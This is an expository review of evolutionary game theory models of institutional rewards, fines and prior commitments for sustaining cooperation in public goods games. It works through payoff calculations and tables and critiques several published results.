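Duong and Han calculated what an institution spends between the appearance of a mutant and the moment when one strategy has taken over. Their model covers finite, well-mixed populations and includes the linear public goods game. Let u_i be the expected number of updates with i cooperators if the population starts with one cooperator, and v_i the same number if it starts with one defector. Assuming both starts are equally likely, the expected total cost is

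cost of rewards = (θ/2) × the sum over i from 1 to N − 1 of (u_i + v_i) × i

and for fines, N − i replaces the last i.

If the incentive exactly cancels the defectors' advantage, strategies change only by drift, and both sums equal

θN²(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1))

For a population of 100, this is about 51,800 × θ, or 22,000 at θ = 0.424. When θ is below 0.424, rewards cost less than fines because defectors usually outnumber cooperators while both types are present. When θ is higher, fines cost less. But the difference is small at β = 0.1. With the incentive that gives 90% cooperation, a mutant costs the institution about 33,600 in rewards or 33,200 in fines.

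In the long-run calculation, by contrast, rewards cost nine times as much as fines at this level of cooperation. The results differ because Duong and Han stop counting costs once one strategy has taken over. If the next mutant appears 100,000 updates later, rewarding a fully cooperative population in the meantime costs about 6.5 million, far more than the 33,600. Their method suits an institution that stops paying once everyone cooperates and resumes when a defector appears.

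A larger incentive can reduce the total cost if selection is strong. An incentive that barely offsets the defectors' advantage leaves the population drifting, and the institution has to pay throughout. A slightly larger one ends the process sooner. In the limit of very strong selection, raising the reward from 0.424 to 0.45 in the running example cuts the total cost from 22,000 to 13,900.

Duong and Han proved that this effect appears only above a critical selection intensity. For rewards in the running example, the critical value is about 7.1 by their formulas, far above the 0.1 used here. Below the critical value, the total cost always rises with the incentive, so the cheapest scheme is the smallest incentive that achieves the required cooperation. Above it, the institution also has to check a larger incentive at which the cost reaches a second low point. At an intensity of β = 10, for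 example, a reward of 0.426 gives 90% cooperation at a cost of about 22,200, while a reward of 0.56 costs about 21,200 and gives even more cooperation. They proved that there is only one such low point for populations of up to 100, and they expect the same for larger ones.

The collective-risk game has a similar pattern. Duong and colleagues (2025) found that under strong selection, the cost rises, falls and rises again as the incentive increases, and that these swings are larger when the risk of loss is high.

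### Switching between rewards and fines

An institution that knows how many people cooperate can choose the cheaper incentive at every step. If both are equally efficient, it rewards cooperators while cooperators are the minority and fines defectors once defectors are the minority. Duong, Durbac and Han (2022) proved in *Cost optimisation of hybrid institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in finite populations* that this never costs more than using only one of the two. Switching leaves the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors unchanged, so the level of cooperation stays the same.

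For 90% cooperation in the running example, the mixed scheme reduces the total cost per mutant from over 33,000 to about 8,900. The saving grows with the population size N, because the costs of pure rewards and pure fines contain a sum that increases with the logarithm of N, while the corresponding sum for the mixed scheme stays bounded. Switching lowers the cost unless one incentive is at least N − 1 times as efficient as the other, which is 99 times in the running example.

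The mixed scheme also avoids paying rewards indefinitely. The institution uses fines when everyone cooperates and offers rewards when everyone defects, so in either case it has nobody to fine or reward. It spends money only while both types are present, so the calculation for a single mutant includes all of its spending.

The institution needs reliable information about how many people cooperate. Duong and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that mutants are equally likely to appear among cooperators and among defectors, although a population that cooperates 90% of the time will mostly produce mutants who defect. They consider their results most useful over periods long enough for one strategy to take over but too short for another mutant to appear. Their 2025 paper weights the two starting points by how often each occurs.

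### When more cooperation lowers the total payoff

Han, Duong and Perc (2024) argue in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* that an institution should maximise social welfare rather than minimise its own spending, because minimising spending does not necessarily leave people better off. They define social welfare as the population's total payoff minus the cost of the incentives.

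The running example shows how the two aims can diverge. The table below gives the average payoff per person, net of the institution's costs, for rare mutations and β = 0.1. The fourth column assumes that 30% of the institution's spending on rewards is lost in administration.

| Fine or reward | Time with full cooperation | Rewards, no loss | Rewards, 30% lost | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
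| 0.2 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.19 | −0.16 |
| 0.424 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| 0.646 | 90% | 1.80 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| 0.79 | 97% | 1.95 | 1.62 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 99.7% | 1.99 | 1.57 | 1.99 |
| 2 | practically 100% | 2.00 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

A reward without losses only moves money from the institution to the cooperators, so increasing it never lowers the total. If 30% is lost, the best reward is about 0.79. A reward of 2 adds a little more cooperation, but the institution wastes money on people who would have cooperated for less. The danger with fines is setting them too low. A fine of 0.2 leaves most people defecting and paying, which is worse than no fine. The calculation assumes the money from fines disappears, so a government that could spend it would lose less.

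Han and colleagues studied a two-player prisoner's dilemma in a finite population of 50, with a mutation rate of 0.001. When the institution spent 1 for every 0.7 of reward, welfare was highest at a reward of about 1.2, where roughly half the population cooperated. Larger rewards produced more cooperation but less welfare. The table shows the same pattern, although cooperation is much higher at the best reward in the running example.

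They also report that, when a fine of 3 cost the institution 1, welfare peaked at a fine of about 1.6, with 80% cooperation. This is hard to reconcile with the model as they describe it, in which the institution pays only for the defectors it fines. Larger fines should leave so few defectors that the cost almost disappears. With their parameter values, the average payoff after costs should be about 0.7 at a fine of 1.6 and over 0.9 at a fine of 3. A moderate fine would be best if the institution had to pay for enforcement even when nobody defected, as with a standing police force.

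*Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) extends the analysis to the public goods game in finite populations. It proves that the reward that maximises welfare is either zero or close to the value that cancels the defectors' advantage, and that it gets closer to this value as selection becomes stronger. The same holds for fines. In a population of 100, rewards give higher welfare than equally efficient fines as long as each unit spent changes a player's payoff by at least 0.087.

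However, the paper adds up payoffs only while both strategies are present, as Duong and Han did with costs. A reward that quickly establishes cooperation shortens this period, and the total leaves out the high payoffs that follow. In the running example, a very large reward without losses therefore yields about 40% less total welfare than the best one, even though the population cooperates practically all the time. The same omission understates the long-run value of fines, since their main benefit is a cooperative population in which they are seldom needed. The paper's results describe the transition between strategies, so an institution planning for the long run should not use them to choose the size of a fine or reward.

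Institutions can also support people who already reward or punish each other. Han and colleagues found that peer punishment usually produced more cooperation but lower welfare than peer rewards. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of peer incentive with an outside institution. Paying the players who rewarded or punished others raised cooperation and welfare substantially, while paying ordinary cooperators had little effect. These results come from two-player games in infinite populations and on square lattices, so they may not hold for groups in a finite, well-mixed population.

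## Commitments made before the game

An outside institution can fine every defector, but courts and similar bodies often enforce only what people have agreed to. Models of prior commitment therefore add a stage before the public goods game in which players can promise to contribute. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts compare this stage to treaty ratification in *Evolution of Commitment and Level of Participation in Public Goods Games*. The Kyoto Protocol needed at least 55 parties to enter into force and the Montreal Protocol at least 11, while a convention on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic needed every negotiating country.

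In one model, any member of a group can propose that everyone commit to contributing an amount c. The others accept or refuse without knowing what the rest will do. If at least F members commit, counting the proposers, the game goes ahead and the proposers split an arrangement cost ε. If fewer commit, the proposers refuse to play and everyone receives nothing. Anyone who commits and then defects pays a compensation δ, which the proposers share. If nobody proposes an agreement, the group plays the ordinary game.

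There are five types of player:

| Type | Proposes an agreement | Accepts one | Contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | Yes | Yes | If at least F members commit |
| Cooperator | No | Yes | Always |
| Defector | No | No | Never |
| Fake committer | No | Yes | Never |
| Commitment free rider | No | Yes | Only if there is an agreement |

Han and colleagues left out players who propose an agreement and then defect, and players who contribute but refuse to commit, because other strategies dominate them.

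### Payoffs with and without an agreement

Suppose a group has k proposers and n − k players of one other type. If the others are cooperators or commitment free riders, everyone contributes, so a proposer earns rc − c − ε/k and the others earn rc − c. With fake committers,

payoff of a proposer = rkc/n − c − ε/k + (n − k)δ/k

payoff of a fake committer = rkc/n − δ

If the group includes defectors, the game goes ahead only if k is at least F. Each proposer then earns rkc/n − c − ε/k, and each defector earns rkc/n.

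One of the paper's main cases has groups of five from a population of 100, with r = 4, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 2. In a group with three proposers, the payoffs are:

| The other two players | Each proposer earns | Each of the others earns |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators or commitment free riders | 2.92 | 3.00 |
| Fake committers | 2.65 | 0.40 |
| Defectors, F = 3 | 1.32 | 2.40 |
| Defectors, F = 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 |

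Rare proposers avoid the large payoff losses that hold back rare peer punishers. A lone proposer with F of at least 2 doesn't play, so it earns nothing, like the defectors around it. Its strategy can become more common by random drift until proposers start to meet each other.

This depends on when proposers pay the arrangement cost. If they had to pay it before knowing who would accept, a lone proposer would lose 0.25 per game. In the running example with F = 5, proposers would then have to make up more than about 47% of a very large population to earn more than defectors.

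### How many players have to commit

Han and colleagues worked out when a proposer is more likely to take over from each of the three defecting types than the reverse. For large populations, with H_n standing for 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, the conditions are

against commitment free riders: ε < (r − 1)c/H_n

against fake committers: δ > [(n − r)c + εH_n]/(nH_(n−1))

against defectors: ε < (r + F − n − 1)c/(H_n − H_(F−1))

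Only the last condition contains F. It comes from the groups in which the game goes ahead despite some defectors. These groups can contain from F to n − 1 proposers, so there are n − F possible compositions. In each of them, a proposer contributes c while a defector receives the same share without contributing. In a group where everyone contributes, each proposer gains (r − 1)c. This gain must exceed the n − F contributions plus the arrangement costs, so the number of refusals an agreement allows, n − F, must be less than r − 1.

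For groups of five with c = 1, this gives:

| r | Fewest commitments (F) | Arrangement cost must be below | Compensation must exceed, if ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.28 | 0.15 |

The effect of group size again depends on whether r or r/n stays fixed. At r = 3, an agreement can tolerate only one refusal, whether the group has five members or 50. If r/n stays at 0.6, the minimum share of members who must agree falls from four out of five to six out of 10 and 18 out of 40.

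The minimum F is not always the best. In the running example with ε = 0.25, a lone proposer who requires four commitments takes over from defectors with probability 0.016, compared with 0.014 for one who requires all five, because the less strict proposer can start playing sooner. But a lone defector takes over from the less strict proposers with probability 0.0034, about ten times as often as from the strict ones, because it can refuse to commit and still benefit.

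Han and colleagues found numerically that the most common participation level rises with the arrangement cost and falls with r. For r = 3, ε = 0.25 and a selection intensity of 0.25, the most common level was four out of five. The compensation had almost no effect on it.

A strict requirement is a threat that lowers the proposers' own payoff if they carry it out. When one player out of five refuses to commit in the running example, four proposers with F = 5 earn nothing, although they would earn 1.34 each by going ahead without the fifth. In the model they never go ahead, because their strategy is fixed. Real negotiators might give in, and a player who expected this would do best to refuse and would earn 2.4.

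### How common commitment becomes

With r = 4, ε = 0.25, δ = 2 and β = 0.25, the population spends 66% of its time with proposers, 16% with cooperators and 16% with defectors. Fake committers and commitment free riders are practically absent. Without commitments, the same population would cooperate only 0.3% of the time.

However, this comparison overstates the effect of commitment, because the model includes a separate proposer strategy for each F from 1 to 5, making proposers five of the nine strategies. Without selection, proposers would account for 56% of the time, and proposers and cooperators together for 67%. Selection therefore raises cooperation from 67% to 82%, a much smaller increase than the one from 0.3%. Han and colleagues also report that cooperation falls below 50% once the arrangement cost exceeds roughly 0.25 to 0.3, which is lower than the 67% expected without selection.

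In a version of the model where agreements last several rounds, proposers who discover fake committers can end the agreement and collect the compensation at once, or continue as long as enough members contribute. For r = 3 and ε = 0.25, proposers could be lenient if the agreement lasted fewer than 10 rounds. Beyond about 40 rounds, they did best by insisting on four contributors, the same number they had required at the start. Tolerating a fake committer slightly lowers the proposer's payoff in every round, so the total loss grows with the length of the agreement.

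### Arranging the agreement is itself a public good

Everyone in the group benefits from an agreement, but only the proposers pay for it. In a population of proposers with ε = 0.25, each pays 0.05 per game. A cooperator who accepts every agreement but proposes none saves that amount. This small advantage is enough that cooperators tend to replace proposers, much as they gradually replace peer punishers. Defectors then tend to replace cooperators, and proposers tend to replace defectors.

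*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* classes both commitment free riders and fake committers as second-order free riders. Commitment free riders do more damage in the rare-mutation results because they defect when nobody proposes, but a mixture of proposers and commitment free riders can cooperate very well. A player surrounded by free riders gains by proposing, since without an agreement nobody would contribute. In a very large population with the values of the running example and ε = 0.25, the mixture settles at 54% proposers. About 98% of groups then contain at least one proposer, so nearly everyone contributes.

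*When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* used a two-player model in which a population could contain a mixture of strategies. Over a wide range of parameter values, the most common state was a mixture of players who propose agreements and players who accept them but don't pay for them. Without these acceptors, defectors took over if proposers had to pay before knowing the other player's intentions. Calculations that allow only uniform populations can therefore understate the cooperation that commitments support when selection is strong enough to maintain a mixture.

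### Refusing to play or restricting the benefit

Calling off the game when some players won't commit also deprives those who would have contributed. In *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games*, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2014) compared this response with one in which the game always goes ahead but refusers receive less. The proposers pay an additional cost for the restriction, and each refuser receives only a fraction ψ of a committed player's share. The whole pool is still distributed, so the other players receive what the refusers lose.

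The next table uses the running example with an arrangement cost of 0.25 and a restriction cost of 0.5.

| Response to refusers | Four proposers, one refuser: proposer | Refuser | One proposer, four refusers: proposer | Refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to play | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Play without restriction | 1.34 | 2.40 | −0.65 | 0.60 |
| Restrict, ψ = 0.5 | 1.48 | 1.33 | −0.75 | 0.50 |
| Restrict, ψ = 0.25 | 1.64 | 0.71 | −0.25 | 0.38 |

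Restriction does well when several proposers share its cost, but a lone proposer loses by it, and the long-run results reflect both effects. With the selection intensity of the running example and a compensation of 2, proposers who refused to play made up the whole population 64% of the time. Those who restricted refusers reached 70% at ψ = 0.25 but only 36% at ψ = 0.5, while defectors reached 50% at the higher value. By the paper's formula for large populations, restriction is the better response in this example if refusers receive less than about a third of a full share.

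Only one of the five strategies in this model proposes commitments, so without selection the population would consist of proposers 20% of the time. The 64% found here is therefore stronger evidence that selection favors commitment than the 66% in the model with nine strategies.

Restriction works better in larger groups. A single refuser can stop a strict agreement, and a larger group is more likely to contain one, while the cost of restriction is shared among more proposers. With a restriction cost of 2, defectors dominated in small groups, and restricting proposers dominated once groups were large enough.

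Restriction requires a way to keep people from the benefit. Han and colleagues mention animals that defend a territory and trade restrictions against countries outside a treaty. But trade restrictions cannot reduce an outsider's share of a public good such as a stable climate.

### Letting an authority arrange the agreement

Free riding on the arrangement cost stops being a problem if everyone who accepts the commitment has to pay part of it. In *Centralized versus Personalized Commitments and Their Influence on Cooperation in Group Interactions* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2017), a central authority asks all group members to commit. If at least F accept, those who accept share the cost equally, and any of them who defect pay a fine, which nobody receives. If fewer than F accept, the group plays the ordinary game.

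In large populations, committed cooperators do better than fake committers only if the fine exceeds c(1 − r/n), the net loss from contributing, which is 0.4 in the running example. More than half the group must also commit, because with a lower requirement, players who contribute only when there is no agreement become too successful.

Han and colleagues compared the two systems for r = 3, an arrangement cost of 0.5, a penalty of 4, F = 4 and β = 0.25:

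| | Players arrange agreements | An authority arranges them |
|---|---|---|
| Proposers, or committed cooperators | 42% | 97% |
| Cooperators outside that group | 13% | under 3% |
| All defecting types | 45% | under 3% |

When the authority required all five members to commit, committed cooperators reached a frequency of 100%. When it required only one or two to commit (F = 1 or 2), defection was the most common outcome even under weak selection. An authority that requires too few commitments therefore does worse than players who make their own arrangements.

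At F = 4, the figures again depend on counting only uniform populations. One defector in a group with four committed cooperators earns 2.4, while a committed cooperator earns 1.9 when all five members commit. Defectors would therefore settle at about 9% of a very large population. Strong selection would hold a finite population near this mixture, although the paper reports full commitment at F = 4. The practical difference is modest, because about 93% of groups would still reach an agreement. If the agreement requires all five members to commit, a defector stops it and gains nothing, so the mixture disappears.

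The authority in this model charges only the arrangement cost and has no interests of its own. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it might also have to find participants and run courts or a police force, which would add to the cost. They also acknowledge that organisations might compete for the role if it were profitable.

### Combining commitment with punishment

When there is no agreement, players can also punish defectors. Han and Lenaerts (2016), in *A synergy of costly punishment and commitment in cooperation dilemmas*, studied a two-player game in which one strategy proposes a commitment with probability q and otherwise acts as a peer punisher. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. To compare the two methods, they assumed that arranging an agreement and imposing a fine both cost ε, and that compensation and fines both equalled δ.

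Punishment alone is more likely to displace the defecting types than to be displaced by them if the fine δ exceeds ε + 2c. For commitment alone, the compensation δ only has to exceed c + 3ε/4, but ε must also be below 2(b − c)/3. With b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.25, the fine has to exceed 2.25 and the compensation 1.19. If ε rises above 1.33, commitment free riders defeat a strategy that always proposes an agreement. Raising the compensation doesn't prevent this, because free riders never break an agreement and so never owe it.

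Occasional punishment makes defection less profitable even when nobody has proposed an agreement. A strategy that mixes proposing agreements with any amount of punishment can succeed if the fine is large enough. In the numerical results, the combination had the largest advantage over the separate strategies when the cost of arranging agreements was high and the penalty was above a certain level. This result is for two-player games, and in larger groups a punisher may have to fine several defectors.

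### Paying people to join or to comply

An institution with a limited budget could spend it on rewarding people for joining an agreement or on making them keep it. Ogbo and colleagues examined this choice in a population of 100 firms, where a pair does best if the two adopt different technologies. A third party arranges the agreement, and the firm with the more profitable technology compensates the other.

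At every budget they tested, rewards for keeping agreements produced more coordination than penalties for breaking them when the whole budget went to compliance. A firm can avoid the penalty by not joining, but a reward for compliance also makes joining more attractive. They conclude that an institution should divide its budget between rewarding joining and encouraging compliance, but the best division depends on the game. In one of their two games, coordination under rewards fell towards zero as more of the budget went to joining, because firms could collect the reward for joining and then break the agreement.

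Their game is about coordination, so it doesn't show how to divide a budget in a public goods game. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) deals with public goods, but in populations with spatial structure. According to Ogbo and colleagues' summary of related work, incentives for commitment increase cooperation in such populations.

### Who enforces the compensation

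All these models assume that agreements are enforced. Han and colleagues (2014) state explicitly that an institution makes defaulters pay. Without this enforcement, a lone fake committer among proposers in the running example would earn 2.4 while the proposers earned about 1.95, and agreements would become worthless. Commitment therefore leaves part of the problem to whoever provides the enforcement, as pool punishment does.

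Enforcement does not have to be very reliable. With ε = 0.25, a lone fake committer earns less than the proposers if the compensation is above about 0.47. If the agreed compensation is 2, an enforcer who collects it one time in four is enough. This also explains why Han and colleagues found that larger compensations brought little improvement. Once fake committers are rare, the remaining losses come from players who refuse agreements or never pay to arrange them, and compensation does not affect either group.

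Reputation can replace an enforcer. *A commitment account of norm externalisation* cites the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that people keep agreements because they would lose future ones by cheating. Reputation cannot work this way in the basic model, where players meet only once and anonymously. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* suggests, alternatively, that evolution has given many people a disposition to cooperate as long as they are sufficiently sure that others will. Such people need reassurance more than a penalty, but someone who only pretends to commit could exploit them unless people could recognise who has the disposition.

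### Experiments on commitment

Chen and Komorita tested commitments in a public goods experiment in 1994. As Han and colleagues describe it, group members could communicate and make an agreement before the game. Contributions were high when the agreement was binding. When it was not binding or nobody enforced it, defection was widespread, as the model predicts when compensation is low. But players bound by an agreement had no way to break it, so the experiment could not show how large the compensation has to be.

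Cherry and McEvoy (2013) instead had players who committed pay a deposit, which they got back only if they contributed. Contributions were substantial when the deposit was high enough, and the most successful rule was to abandon the public good if anyone refused to commit. That rule matches the strict proposers in the model, except that the experimenters, not the players, offered the agreement.

Both experiments support the prediction that enforced agreements increase contributions, but neither tests the effect of the arrangement cost, which was zero in both. In the models, this cost largely determines whether proposers succeed, and it gives other players a reason to let someone else propose. A suitable experiment would vary the cost and let players decide whether to pay it.

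Players may also commit without a formal agreement. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001) let players commit to their contributions in small steps while the game was running. This limits how much more than the others anyone can commit at a time, and so how much they can be exploited. Their first experiment provided evidence that the chance to commit can increase production of the public good. Incremental commitment requires no proposer or compensation, but players have to see what others have already committed, whereas players in the models above accept or refuse without that information.
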